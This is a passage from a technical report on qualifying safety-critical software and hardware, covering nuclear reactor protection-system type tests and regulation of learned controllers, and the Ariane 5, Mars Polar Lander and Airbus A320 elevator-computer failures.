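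A protection system may have to shut down the reactor during an earthquake, whereas a hospital scanner usually only has to work afterwards. The laboratory therefore has to monitor the protection system's outputs while the shake table is moving. This can reveal a relay that opens for a few milliseconds or a loose connector that interrupts a data link. It can also show how the program responds to the interruption. But shaking the cabinet doesn't give the program new combinations of pressure and temperature readings, because the laboratory generates those signals electrically.

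The test specification lists a pass criterion for each step, such as a response time or an accuracy. The IAEA also accepts longer tests and extra cycles as ways to add margin. If the program receives the same readings throughout, these add margin for wear but not for the program's decisions.

### What the US guide requires of the software

The NRC's *Regulatory Guide 1.209* (2007) covers the qualification of safety computers. A regulatory guide describes a method that the NRC's staff will accept, but an applicant may propose another. The guide builds on IEEE 323-2003, the general US qualification standard at the time, and adds provisions for computers.

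During the test, the computer has to run software and diagnostics representative of those used in operation. The test also has to exercise every part that the safety function needs and every part whose failure could impair it. The answer to the first of the five questions at the start of this report, whether the software was running, is therefore yes.

The answer to the second question, which version it was, is less certain because "representative" software need not be identical to the plant's. Suppliers often qualify a general-purpose platform before any plant has ordered one, so they write a test application that uses the processor, memory and data links much as a plant's program would. This is a sensible way to find out whether the platform computes correctly at 50 °C, but the type test may have run a program that no plant will use.

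NRC's *Staff Responses to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1142* records objections from parts of the nuclear industry. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, and the supplier AREVA NP wanted the guide to accept analysis and operating experience, as well as type tests, for equipment in mild environments. The staff allowed combinations of these methods but kept type testing as the preferred one. They argued that testing is necessary to show that "the software items or system" meets its requirements over the range of environmental conditions.

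This argument is stronger for computers than for brackets. An engineer can calculate the stress in a bracket fairly well, but it is much harder to calculate what a network of computers will do when one data link starts losing messages in high humidity.

AREVA NP also objected to the record-keeping, calling the benefit marginal and the cost substantial. The staff replied that the plant needs the records to deal promptly with safety problems. They said the records should include the software and hardware configuration used in the test and the reports on software verification. Similar records for a neural network would let an inspector find out years later which weights the laboratory had tested.

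The staff and a group of utilities also disagreed about whether to use the same specimen for every environmental test. The utilities wanted to use different specimens, partly because the most demanding configuration for one test may not be the most demanding for another, but the staff insisted on the same one. The IAEA allows a separate specimen for the interference tests. Using one specimen matters for hardware because heat may weaken a joint that then breaks under vibration. For software, it is enough that every specimen runs the same version.

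The guide was still in its original version in November 2023, when the NRC decided to revise it, according to the agency's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review*. By then the NRC had updated its general guide on environmental qualification to endorse IEC/IEEE 60780-323, the 2016 standard that replaced IEEE 323-2003. The two guides therefore cited different editions, which the NRC thought could lead to technical or regulatory disputes. The staff planned to begin the technical evaluation in fiscal year 2024 and then publish a draft for comment. The reasons given in the review all concern consistency with newer standards, not learned software.

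### What heat, smoke and interference did to a test channel

Korsah and colleagues deliberately exceeded normal conditions to find out how a digital protection system fails under physical stress. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built one complete channel from commercial parts. One unit converted analogue signals to digital data and sent the data over a fibre-optic network. A trip computer compared each value with its limit, exchanged results with the other three channels and checked whether at least two of the four indicated a trip. A separate host computer generated the plant signals, simulated the other three channels and logged the errors.

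The software was running on realistic signals, and the experimenters could see what each disturbance did to the channel's function. They sorted the errors by consequence. A "critical" failure almost certainly prevents the channel from performing its function. A "potentially unsafe" failure would probably do so too, but designers can usually guard against it, for example by making a channel trip when its data stop arriving. A "conditionally safe" failure corrects itself in time, for example when the computer resends a message that was not acknowledged.

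The laboratory ran 16 heat and humidity tests at temperatures from 38 to 71 °C, half at 30% relative humidity and half at 85%. Heat alone caused no failures. At 85% humidity, the fibre-optic modules stopped communicating about 8 °C below their rated maximum, and some of the converters failed temporarily at 49 °C, 11 °C below theirs. The computers kept working at 71 °C, 21 °C above their rating. The manufacturers' temperature ratings were thus too high for some parts and too low for others, which is a good argument for testing the assembled system.

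Electrical interference caused the most errors. High-voltage spikes on the power leads caused upsets within seconds. Radio-frequency fields had no effect below 10 MHz. Between 10 and 200 MHz they caused errors only at field strengths above 20 volts per metre, which is more than nuclear plants typically experience. At 72 volts per metre a power supply burned out, the only permanent failure in the test series.

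In the smoke tests, the experimenters burned electrical cables and exposed the equipment to the fumes for an hour. The smoke contains chlorides and, with moisture, can form conducting paths between contacts. The channel kept working in smoke of about 3 grams per cubic metre, the density a large control-room fire would produce. Other tests used 20 and 160 grams per cubic metre, and the densest smoke left more than 70 times the chloride level at which guidelines often call for cleaning. Upsets typically appeared only after about an hour.

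| Stress | Potentially unsafe errors | Conditionally safe errors | Permanent damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical interference | 55 | 30 | One power supply |
| Heat and humidity | 3 | 2 | None |
| Smoke | 7 | 10 | None |

The study's tables list no critical failures, but that count may be too low. Korsah and colleagues suspected that sparks from the igniters in the smoke tests had made the trip computer send a wrong trip signal, and they gave this as their example of a critical failure.

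Most of the 107 errors were communication errors, such as timeouts and corrupted messages. The study therefore recommended that type tests check how digital links respond to stress. It also recommended checking the response time of the whole digital system, because it works in steps and a delay in one part can hold up the rest.

These tests were evidence about the software because every lost message could have made the program hang, use an old value or fail to recover. A program that handled lost messages badly would probably have failed visibly at least once among so many errors, so the likelihood ratio for that kind of defect was well below 1.

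The ratio could have been close to 1 for a wrong trip limit. Suppose the reactor should trip at a pressure of 16.5 megapascals, but a programmer has entered 16.9. If the laboratory raises the simulated pressure to 17.5, the channel will trip with either limit. Repeating the test in heat, smoke and interference would not reveal the error unless someone noticed that the trip came slightly late.

### Which stresses matter to a plant

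In its part of the study, Brookhaven National Laboratory examined how much these stresses would add to the risk of a reactor accident. It started from an existing risk model of the Surry nuclear plant in Virginia, in which failures of instruments and controls contributed 0.15% of the estimated frequency of core damage. A stress counted as significant if it could raise this contribution at least tenfold.

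Temperatures up to 40 °C were not significant, and neither was continuous vibration, even at a level equipment on a helicopter would experience. Humidity was significant in rooms at 40 °C. The significance of lightning and smoke depended on how soon staff noticed a failure. The added risk was below the threshold if they found the failure within 12 hours, at the next shift check, but above it if the failure went unnoticed for 31 days, until the next scheduled test.

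Korsah and colleagues warned that these results came from a single plant and from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Still, the results suggest that detecting a failure quickly can matter as much as preventing it. Self-diagnosis can detect a failed circuit board or a data link that has stopped transmitting. It would not normally detect a neural network giving a confident wrong answer, because the hardware and the data format would have no fault.

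For its part of the study, Sandia National Laboratories examined smoke damage to chips and circuit boards. In 27 tests, it measured how much smoke reduced the electrical resistance between neighbouring contacts, using bare boards, acrylic-coated boards and boards inside a computer case. The later NRC draft reported that a polyurethane coating substantially reduced the damage in related tests, but it advised against adding smoke to the type test because nobody had a practical and repeatable way to do it. Plants rely on fire protection instead, so a computer can be qualified without being tested in smoke.

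### Where equipment qualification stops

The IAEA's guide on equipment qualification, SSG-69, excludes the verification and validation of software from its scope and refers readers to other guides, including the IAEA's *Design of Instrumentation and Control Systems for Nuclear Power Plants*. Verification checks that each stage of development correctly carries out the previous one, and validation checks that the finished system does what the plant needs.

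Besides requiring software to run during type tests, SSG-69 includes the final versions of the firmware and application software in the "qualified configuration", the exact arrangement to which the result applies. It also requires a justification whenever a change could affect the qualification. This is stricter than the Californian scheme, which treats two versions with different software as the same product.

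US usage is less consistent. An early NRC guide limited "qualification" to showing that electrical equipment can perform its safety function. But in the dispute over the 2007 guide, NRC staff wrote that equipment qualification of control systems means both functional and environmental qualification, and that they do not explicitly distinguish between the two. Different documents still cover different parts of the work. NRC's *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants*, for example, deals with functional reliability, design quality and secure development. If a supplier calls a US safety computer "qualified", a buyer should ask which of these kinds of evidence the supplier means.

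IEC 63413, the March 2026 platform standard, also distinguishes the platform from the plant's own functions. ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, publishes a document on licensing safety software that makes a similar division, with a chapter on platform qualification and separate chapters on the requirements, design and implementation of a particular system.

This division saves work because a supplier can qualify one platform and sell it to twenty plants, each of which then has to justify only its own functions. But a buyer may mistake the platform's qualification for approval of whatever runs on it.

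### On which side the weights fall

The weights of a trip channel's neural network, like the valve computer's network, belong most naturally to the plant's application. But the short program that multiplies the weights by the readings could be the same in every plant, and a supplier could qualify it with the platform. The table divides up a hypothetical trip channel in which a neural network estimates how close the reactor coolant is to boiling.

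| Part of the channel | Evidence that would cover it |
|---|---|
| Processor boards, power supply and data links | Type test of the platform |
| Program that carries out the network's arithmetic | Platform software qualification, with the type test as a check under stress |
| Program used for training | Tool qualification, if the supplier provides it with the platform |
| Weights | Verification of the plant's application |
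| Choice of training data | Verification of the plant's application |

A supplier could make the division less clear by delivering a trained network as a built-in platform function, for example to detect faulty sensors. The qualified product would then include the network's weights, but their accuracy would still depend on whether the plant's sensors and operating conditions resemble those in the training data, so the plant would need its own evidence.

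If retraining changes only the weights, a short written justification could be enough to keep the heat and vibration results. But a larger network can undermine the physical test. Suppose the channel has to respond within 100 milliseconds. The old network took 60 milliseconds, and repeated messages in the heat test added as much as 30, for a worst case of 90. If the new network takes 80 milliseconds, the same delay brings the worst case to 110, which exceeds the limit even though the computer is unchanged. The laboratory would have to repeat at least the timing part of the test.

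Missing readings are another difficulty. A conventional channel can simply trip when its data stop, but a network needs a number for every input, so the designer has to decide what to supply when a converter fails. Repeating the last value might make a rising pressure look steady, and supplying zero could create a combination of inputs that never occurred in training. Physical stress produces these faults, so a type test with the actual network running would be useful evidence of how the channel handles them, but a platform test with a substitute application would not be.

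A physical test can cover only a tiny fraction of the network's ordinary decisions. The host computer in the Oak Ridge experiment could generate 16 analogue signals. If each signal has its own fixed limit, an engineer can test just below and just above every limit with 32 checks. A network's output, however, can depend on the combination of signals, and with only ten levels per signal there are 10¹⁶ combinations. Trying them all at 1,000 per second would take about 317,000 years. Many of these combinations are physically impossible, and mathematical proofs can sometimes cover whole regions at once. Both facts reduce the problem, but neither depends on testing the computer at high temperature.

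### One defect in four channels

The four channels protect the reactor well if they fail independently. Suppose each fails to respond on one demand in 1,000. Since two working channels are enough, the system fails only if three or four channels fail together. With p as the failure probability of one channel:

P(system fails) = 4 × p³ × (1 − p) + p⁴

The first term covers the four ways in which exactly three channels can fail, and the second covers the failure of all four. For p = 0.001, the result is about 4 × 10⁻⁹, or four failures per billion demands.

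Now suppose all four channels run the same program, and a defect in it prevents a trip on one demand in 100,000. If the defect affects every channel at once, the system fails with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per demand, which is 2,500 times the probability that three or four channels fail independently. The next table shows what the plant gains by improving each part.

| Change | Three or more independent failures | Shared defect | Total, approximately |
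|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Each channel's hardware ten times as reliable | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Shared defect ten times as rare | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |

Making the hardware ten times as reliable has almost no effect on the total. Physical qualification is still necessary, because without it heat or an earthquake could also disable all four channels at once. But once the plant has dealt with those causes, further hardware testing would do little to reduce the remaining risk. The figure of one in 100,000 is an assumption, and a later section explains how much failure-free operation would be needed to support it.

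The assumption that all four channels fail together is pessimistic, because each channel has its own sensors and their readings differ slightly. If a network goes wrong only in a very narrow range of readings, two channels' readings may fall inside the range and two outside it, and the reactor still trips. If the range is wider than the differences between the sensors, all four channels will probably fail. Korsah and colleagues mention one case from operating experience in which a software defect kept a digital protection system from setting a trip output, but a redundant output tripped the reactor.

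A more dependable remedy is a second system that works differently, such as simple analogue circuits with their own limits. If it fails on one demand in 100, independently of the main system, the combined probability falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷. Putting a different neural network in each channel would probably help less. Four networks with different structures may still make the same mistake if their developers trained them on the same data that contained no example of the accident.

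### What regulators have written about AI

As of October 2026, no licensed power reactor is publicly known to rely on a learned controller for a safety function. Regulators have so far been preparing for proposals to use one.

In a 2024 gap assessment for the NRC, analysts looked for places where existing US guidance might not fit AI, and found potential gaps in 71 regulatory guides. One potential gap is that testing programmes may omit AI. If a guide lists the pumps, valves and instruments that a plant has to test before start-up, but no AI systems, a plant could follow the guide completely and never test them. The plant might still be safe, and someone might still notice the omission.

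In a 2024 joint paper, the US, UK and Canadian nuclear regulators proposed judging an AI system by how serious its failure would be and how much it does without a person. By that measure, a network that searches maintenance records needs far less evidence than one that can trip a reactor. A network that could prevent a trip would be near the top of both scales, since a protection system acts faster than an operator could step in.

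In the UK, ONR and the Environment Agency have run a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies discuss proposed uses of AI before anyone applies for permission. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental organisation, published its RegLab report in 2026. The NRC's web pages from late 2026 use the term "super intelligence" for AI, which is useful to know when searching for its newest material.

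The easiest first step for a learned controller would probably be a network that can add a trip but cannot block one. The network could shut the reactor down before the conventional limits were reached if it recognised a dangerous combination of readings. A defect in its decisions could cause needless shutdowns, which are expensive and put some strain on the plant, but the conventional channels would still trip at their usual limits. The plant's operator would still have to show that the network couldn't delay those channels, for instance by overloading a shared processor or data link. A type test with the actual network running would be good evidence for that.

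## Ariane 5 and Mars Polar Lander: qualified hardware and untested software conditions

A physical test can reveal a software defect only if the software runs during the test and receives the signals that trigger the defect. Tests before two space accidents in the 1990s did not supply those signals. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, because a number in its guidance software grew too large on the new rocket's path. NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its descent in 1999, probably because its software treated a signal from the unfolding legs as a landing.

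Ariane 5 and Mars Polar Lander both ran conventional programs, not learned controllers, and investigators could trace each defect to a few lines of code. The accidents are still relevant to neural networks because both defects were systematic, like a network's errors, and had an effect only under inputs that nobody had tested.

### A guidance unit from an older rocket

Ariane 5 measured its movements with an inertial reference unit, which contained laser gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer that calculated the rocket's angles and velocities. The main computer used these figures to steer the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two units with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running as a backup. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, described the unit's design as practically the same as on the older Ariane 4, particularly the software.

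Part of that software aligned the unit before launch by finding north and the vertical while the rocket stood still. On Ariane 4 this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This let controllers restart a countdown stopped in its last seconds without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets' units would stay alike.

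The alignment function calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On 4 June 1996, the value exceeded that limit 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine. The conversion raised an exception, a signal that an operation has failed, and the unit's computer shut down. The alignment function would have stopped by itself about ten seconds later.

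The backup unit failed first, and the active unit failed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. This was a common-cause failure, like the shared defect in four reactor channels. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply, aerodynamic forces tore off its boosters, and the self-destruct system blew it up.

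### A shutdown rule meant for broken hardware

The specification for Ariane 5's inertial reference unit required its processor to stop after any exception. This is reasonable if a random hardware failure caused the exception, because the backup unit is then probably healthy. Lions attributed the rule to a culture within the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. On Ariane 5's first flight, a design error caused the exception, and both units shut down although their hardware was working.

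The rocket didn't need the number that caused the shutdown, because alignment has no purpose after lift-off. If the unit had abandoned the calculation instead of shutting down, it could have kept sending usable attitude data. The board recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best estimate, and that no software function should run in flight unless it is needed.

A neural network might not have triggered the shutdown rule, because a network normally returns a command in the usual format even when the readings are unfamiliar.

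The unit's designers found seven variables whose conversion could overflow, protected four, and left three unprotected to keep the processor's load below a target of 80%. They believed the three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data, and the project's partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

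### What the qualification had covered

The supplier rigorously tested the unit for all environmental factors, at levels beyond those expected on Ariane 5. These tests were good evidence that the hardware would survive the launch, and the board found nothing to suggest that noise or vibration contributed to the accident. But no test subjected the unit to Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory.

A laboratory can put the unit on a turntable that reproduces the rocket's rotation. It cannot reproduce the rocket's sustained acceleration, but it can replace the accelerometers' output with simulated signals. According to Lions, such a test would have exposed the failure.

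The project had another opportunity at its simulation facility, where engineers ran many closed-loop simulations of complete flights. Much of the equipment was real, but software models replaced the two inertial units. Engineers used the real unit only in simpler tests of electrical connections and data exchange.

| Test | Real inertial unit? | Ariane 5 trajectory? | Could it expose the overflow? |
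|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental tests of the unit | Yes | No | No |
| Electrical and data-exchange tests | Yes | No | No |
| Closed-loop flight simulations | No | Yes | No |
| Turntable with simulated accelerometer signals (never run) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The project had tested the real unit and simulated the new trajectory, but had never run the real unit in a simulation of that trajectory. It originally planned to include the real units in the flight simulations by feeding them artificial sensor signals, but dropped this plan in 1992. Its engineers argued that equipment tests had already fully qualified the units and that the artificial signals would be too imprecise for checking navigation accuracy. They also argued that only a model could simulate the units' failures, and that the simulation facility calculated in steps of 6 milliseconds while the unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond.

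The board considered these arguments technically valid but thought the project should have accepted less accuracy to test the whole system. Finding an overflow takes much less precision than checking whether a rocket reaches the right orbit. Even rough signals could have caused the overflow if they represented a high enough horizontal velocity.

The first argument is the most relevant here because its reason for not testing the unit with the rest of the system was that the unit was already qualified. The environmental tests could not support that conclusion, since a unit with the overflow defect would pass them as often as one without it, giving a likelihood ratio of 1.

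After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software on a computer with the trajectory from the actual flight, and it failed in the same way. The software and the flight data were enough to reproduce the defect without a rocket or a shake table.

### Reusing a unit under new inputs

The unit had a good record on Ariane 4, and similarity to proven equipment is an accepted route to qualification. The hardware was similar in the ways relevant to vibration and heat, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, which mattered for the software.

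To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the horizontal bias had never exceeded 10,000 on Ariane 4. The limit of 32,767 would then have been more than three times the highest recorded value, and a designer could sensibly have called this a large margin. If the value grew in proportion to the velocity, Ariane 5 would have produced 50,000, which is above the limit. A hundred more successful Ariane 4 flights would have added no evidence about that value, because none of them could have reached it.

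Engineers who reuse a unit need to compare the temperature, vibration and radiation in its old and new uses to decide whether the physical tests still apply. They also need to compare the signals the software will receive to decide whether its track record still applies. Lions argued that the specification of every mission-critical device should state the operating restrictions that follow from its design. For the inertial unit, stating a maximum horizontal bias would have been enough to reveal the conflict with the new trajectory.

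A single maximum would not be enough for a neural network, because its output can depend on the combination of readings. The developer would have to describe the operating domain as combinations of readings, and the buyer would have to check the new vehicle's data against that description.

The missing comparison was expensive for the European programme. Furniss wrote in *Flight International* that the corrective measures could cost up to $320 million and that the next flight was expected to slip well into 1997.

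### A false landing signal on the way to Mars

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It was designed to send no data during its descent, and nobody heard from it again. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, published its conclusions in the *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). The report's technical chapters, headed *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, analyse the landing software. Deep Space 2 was a pair of small probes that travelled with the lander and also disappeared.

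The lander was to unfold its three legs at about 1,500 metres, while still hanging from its parachute, then drop away from it and brake with its engines. A magnetic sensor in each leg detected contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so the software shut them off as soon as any one sensor detected contact.

The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds. If two readings in a row indicated contact, it set a flag for that leg to "true". At an altitude of 40 metres, the radar enabled the software to act on the flags. The software first ignored as faulty any sensor that was indicating contact at that moment, since the lander was still in the air. It then shut off the engines if any other sensor's flag was true.

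Unfolding a leg could jolt its sensor into giving a brief false signal. If the signal lasted for two readings, the software set the flag and never cleared it. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the sensor correctly showed no contact and passed the health check. But the flag was still true, so the software would have shut off the engines immediately.

At that height the lander was falling at about 13 metres per second. Mars's gravity, about 3.7 m/s², would have accelerated it over the remaining distance:

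impact speed = √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

The planned landing speed was 2.4 metres per second. A columnist for the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's later worked through the published logic with pencil and paper and confirmed that it behaves as the board described.

### How long the false signals lasted

A false signal shorter than 10 milliseconds can never cover two readings, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always does. In between, the result depends on when the signal starts relative to the readings. If the start is random, the probability for a signal lasting d milliseconds is:

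P(flag is set) = (d − 10) / 10, for d between 10 and 20

In tests of an engineering model and of the lander's own legs, the signals had lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds. After the loss, engineers suspected that the model's legs had been unfolded too many times to give representative signals. They therefore used a vacuum chamber at realistic temperatures to test a lander built for a 2001 mission. The table lists the durations that JPL published, along with the probabilities from the formula.

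| Position of the leg | First test | Chance of setting the flag | Second test | Chance of setting the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 12 ms | 20% | 16 ms | 60% |
| 120° | 26.5 ms | 100% | 12 ms | 20% |
| 240° | 7.3 ms | 0% | 25 ms | 100% |

One true flag was enough to stop the engines, so the lander would have crashed in either case. The concern about worn legs also shows why a test specimen has to resemble the product in more than strength. A worn hinge may still hold the lander's weight but give the software a different signal.

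### Two tests and a lost requirement

Engineers recorded the false signals in a leg test on 16 June 1997, long before launch, but did not recognise their importance. Two weeks later, software engineers went through the landing code line by line without considering the false signals. The engineer responsible for the sensors was not at that review.

The project's system-level requirements prohibited the use of touchdown data above a certain altitude, at first 12 metres and later 40. This rule was meant to guard against failed sensors and possible false signals, but its text did not mention either. Engineers left the rule out when they copied the requirements into the software specification, so the programmers did not know that they had to discard earlier signals, and the testers had no reason to check that the program did.

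The omission was more dangerous because the software was also required to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere. This was meant to keep the processor's workload constant, since changes in workload had caused trouble on other missions. As a result, the software was already reading the sensors when the legs unfolded.

On 4 June 1998 the project unfolded the legs of the complete spacecraft with the touchdown software running. This test closely resembled the real event, but an error in a wiring drawing had led to incorrect connections, so no sensor signals reached the software. Technicians discovered the problem when they pushed up on the footpads and the software detected no landing. They corrected the wiring, pushed again, and got the right response, but nobody repeated the leg-unfolding test. JPL judged that a repeat might have revealed the defect.

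The test ran the right software on the real spacecraft, so the first two of the five questions had good answers. But it provided almost no evidence about false signals, because with the wrong wiring, a defective program and a sound one would have produced the same result. Pushing on the footpads afterwards showed only that the software could detect a real landing.

The engineers had also simulated a sensor that was permanently stuck on. The software correctly ignored it and landed using the other sensors, which gave the engineers some confidence in the program, but they did not test a signal that came and went.

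### A probable cause that nobody confirmed

Engineers found the defect during a test of the 2001 lander, whose software had the same fault. One engineer pressed the button for simulating touchdown too early, noticed the mistake and released the button. Later in the simulated descent, the engines shut off too soon. The 2001 project corrected the program by adding one line that clears the flag before each new check.

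JPL had little doubt that premature engine shutdown was the probable cause of the loss, but it stressed that no flight data support this conclusion. It also listed six other plausible causes, including a landing site too steep to survive and a shift in the lander's centre of mass. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000), by a separate team, called early shutdown almost certain if the lander reached the final powered descent, though nobody can know whether it did. An official quoted by Harwood at CBS News said that this fault would have caused the loss even if everything else had worked perfectly.

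The evidence that the software was defective is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the defect destroyed this lander. Tests of the legs and the program directly support the finding of a defect, but the defect could have destroyed the lander only if everything else had worked down to an altitude of 40 metres. The Ariane 5 investigators had flight data and recovered both units, so they could establish the cause beyond reasonable doubt.

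### From a measured signal to a software requirement

The environmental tests of the Ariane unit could not reveal its defect at any level of shaking, because they did not include the high horizontal velocity that triggered it. On Mars Polar Lander, a physical test produced the decisive evidence. Unfolding the legs showed what signals the software would receive, including how long a leg's movement would disturb its sensor, which reading the program could not have shown.

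In JPL's assessment of the test programme, the board rated the qualification of the leg deployment as adequate and that of the touchdown sensing as inadequate. The legs unfolded and locked as they should, so the test was a success for the mechanical engineers. The same test also showed a problem for the software, but noticing it required comparing the length of the false touchdown signals with the 10 milliseconds between readings.

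The board could only suggest why nobody did. The mechanical engineers may not have passed on the result in time, or a systems engineer may have assumed that the altitude limit prevented the problem. The project was also short of money and people. Many developers worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and many key technical areas had only one person each.

Given these measurements, a better requirement than demanding more readings in a row is to discard every contact signal from before the 40-metre point, since the legs have stopped moving by then. The software can then keep its fast response of two readings. A false signal of 33 milliseconds can cover four readings, so without this cutoff the software would have to wait for a fifth. After a real touchdown, the fifth reading comes 40 to 50 milliseconds after contact, which leaves almost no time to stop the engines within the 50 milliseconds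 allowed.

A physical test of sensors or mechanisms is most useful for software it does not examine when the laboratory records what the hardware does to the signals, including signals that do not count as hardware failures. The software engineers then use the recordings to write requirements and test cases. For a neural network, the developers would also have to decide whether to train on the recorded disturbances, and would have to keep some of them back for testing.

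### Would better requirements have been enough?

One can object that both accidents were failures of requirements and that more testing is the wrong remedy. The inquiries' findings give this view a lot of support. Lions named the absence of trajectory data from the specification as the main reason nobody ran the turntable test. On Mars Polar Lander, one sentence was never carried over into the software specification. JPL concluded that a routine test of the program would have caught the defect if the software requirements had included protection from the false signals.

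Testers usually derive their test cases from the requirements, so anything missing from the requirements tends to be missing from the tests too. A larger testing budget would not have helped either project if the testers had still worked from the same requirements.

But a requirement prevents an accident only if someone checks whether the software meets it. The designers of the Ariane unit thought they had analysed the risk of overflow, but their reasoning about one variable was wrong. If the specification had included the trajectory, they might have corrected the mistake on paper. If they had repeated it instead, a test with realistic signals would still have exposed it, even if nobody suspected that variable.

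The review of Mars Polar Lander before its arrival is stronger evidence against relying on documents. After NASA lost the lander's companion spacecraft in September 1999, JPL asked more than 50 senior experts to look for ways the landing could fail. According to JPL, they identified a premature touchdown signal as one of them. The contractor's description of the software design and testing satisfied them, but the software did not behave as intended. The fault they missed came to light later, when an engineer who was not checking any requirement pressed a button by accident.

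Realistic tests can also miss defects. Suppose the project had repeated the leg test in 1998 and all three false signals had lasted 12 milliseconds. Each would have had a 20% chance of setting its flag, so the test would have had about a 51% chance (0.8³) of setting no flags and missing the defect. Even if a flag had been set, the engineers would have noticed only if they continued the simulated descent to 40 metres or inspected the computer's memory. A written requirement to discard early signals covers every duration, including those that never occur in the laboratory.

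The objection is right about where both failures began, but the tests are still necessary. The requirement tells engineers which conditions matter, and a realistic test can reveal a condition or an error that they overlooked. Both boards asked for better requirements and more realistic tests. The Lions board recommended including trajectory data in the specifications and running closed-loop tests with as much real equipment as possible. JPL recommended testing spacecraft as they will fly, and NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) advised engineers to repeat a test after correcting a fault in it, unless they have a clear reason not to.

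Requirements alone would be even less reliable for a neural network. A reviewer who knew that the lander had to discard early signals could have searched the program for the line that did so and found it missing. If a network decided when to stop the engines, there would be no such line, so the engineers would have to replay recorded leg signals at many starting times, continue each simulated descent to the ground, and count how often the network stopped the engines too early.

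## The Airbus A320 elevator computer: the same hardware with a different software version

In an Airbus A320, computers move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose. The pilot's sidestick has no mechanical connection to the elevators and sends its signals to these computers, mainly two elevator aileron computers (ELACs). In November 2025 Airbus told airlines to remove one version of the ELAC software from about 6,000 aircraft. Airbus had concluded that radiation could make the computer move the elevators without a command when it ran this version, but not when it ran an earlier version on the same type of hardware.

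The A320 case suggests that resistance to radiation depends on both the chips and the software, so a radiation assessment made with one software version may not hold for the next.

### The flight and the recall

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in clear weather and smooth air when its nose dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to a US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) text reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search site. Of the 124 people on board, 22 had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

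The autopilot stayed on and corrected the dive after four or five seconds. The French investigation bureau, BEA, added in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* that the dive probably happened while one ELAC was taking over from the other. AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) cited an early report that ELAC 2 had malfunctioned. ELAC 2 normally moves the elevators, and ELAC 1 is its backup. If both accounts are right, the system may have detected the fault in ELAC 2 and switched computers, but too late to prevent the dive.

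Airbus alerted airlines on 28 November. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) describes a vulnerability to solar flares in one type of computer, the ELAC B, when it runs software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move so far that the loads exceed the aircraft's structural strength. The alert indicates which combinations of computer and software are vulnerable, as follows.

| Hardware | Software | Vulnerable, according to Airbus |
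|---|---|---|
| ELAC B | Versions before L104, including L103+ | No |
| ELAC B | L104 | Yes |
| ELAC E | All versions | No |

The ELAC B hardware alone can't explain this pattern, because the same hardware is not vulnerable when it runs L103+. The new functions in L104 may not explain it alone either. An ELAC E version called E104 appears in Airbus's list of modifications, and the matching number suggests that its functions are similar to L104's, although Airbus does not confirm this.

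The recall also depended on the aircraft. Among aircraft with L104, it covered the newer "neo" models, but older models only if they had upturned wingtips called sharklets or a function that reduces the load on the wings. Airbus didn't explain this selection, which it made possibly because the same wrong elevator movement is more dangerous on some aircraft than on others.

*Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), required airlines to apply the remedy before the next flight after 29 November. It allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. The US regulator, the FAA (2026), imposed the same requirement.

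The remedy was to go back to L103+. Where mechanics could not load the software on board, they removed both ELACs and installed ELAC B units that already contained it. Airbus estimated three hours of labour. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reported that newer aircraft needed a software update and older ones a "hardware fix", but that fix did not involve new circuits. By the following Monday, fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting, according to The Nation Thailand's *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global Safety Scare*.

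In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency directive and also allowed later ELACs, as long as Airbus approves them and they are not the affected version. It lists a unit that can load software on board as part number 3945129118 with L104 and 3945129117 with L103+, so an inspector can recognise the vulnerable combination from its part number.

### How firmly radiation is established as the cause

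A single-event upset is a change to a stored or processed bit caused by one energetic particle. According to the European Space Agency's *When the Sun disrupts aviation* (2025), some of these particles come from eruptions on the Sun. Others, called galactic cosmic rays, come from outside the solar system and reach aircraft even when the Sun is quiet.

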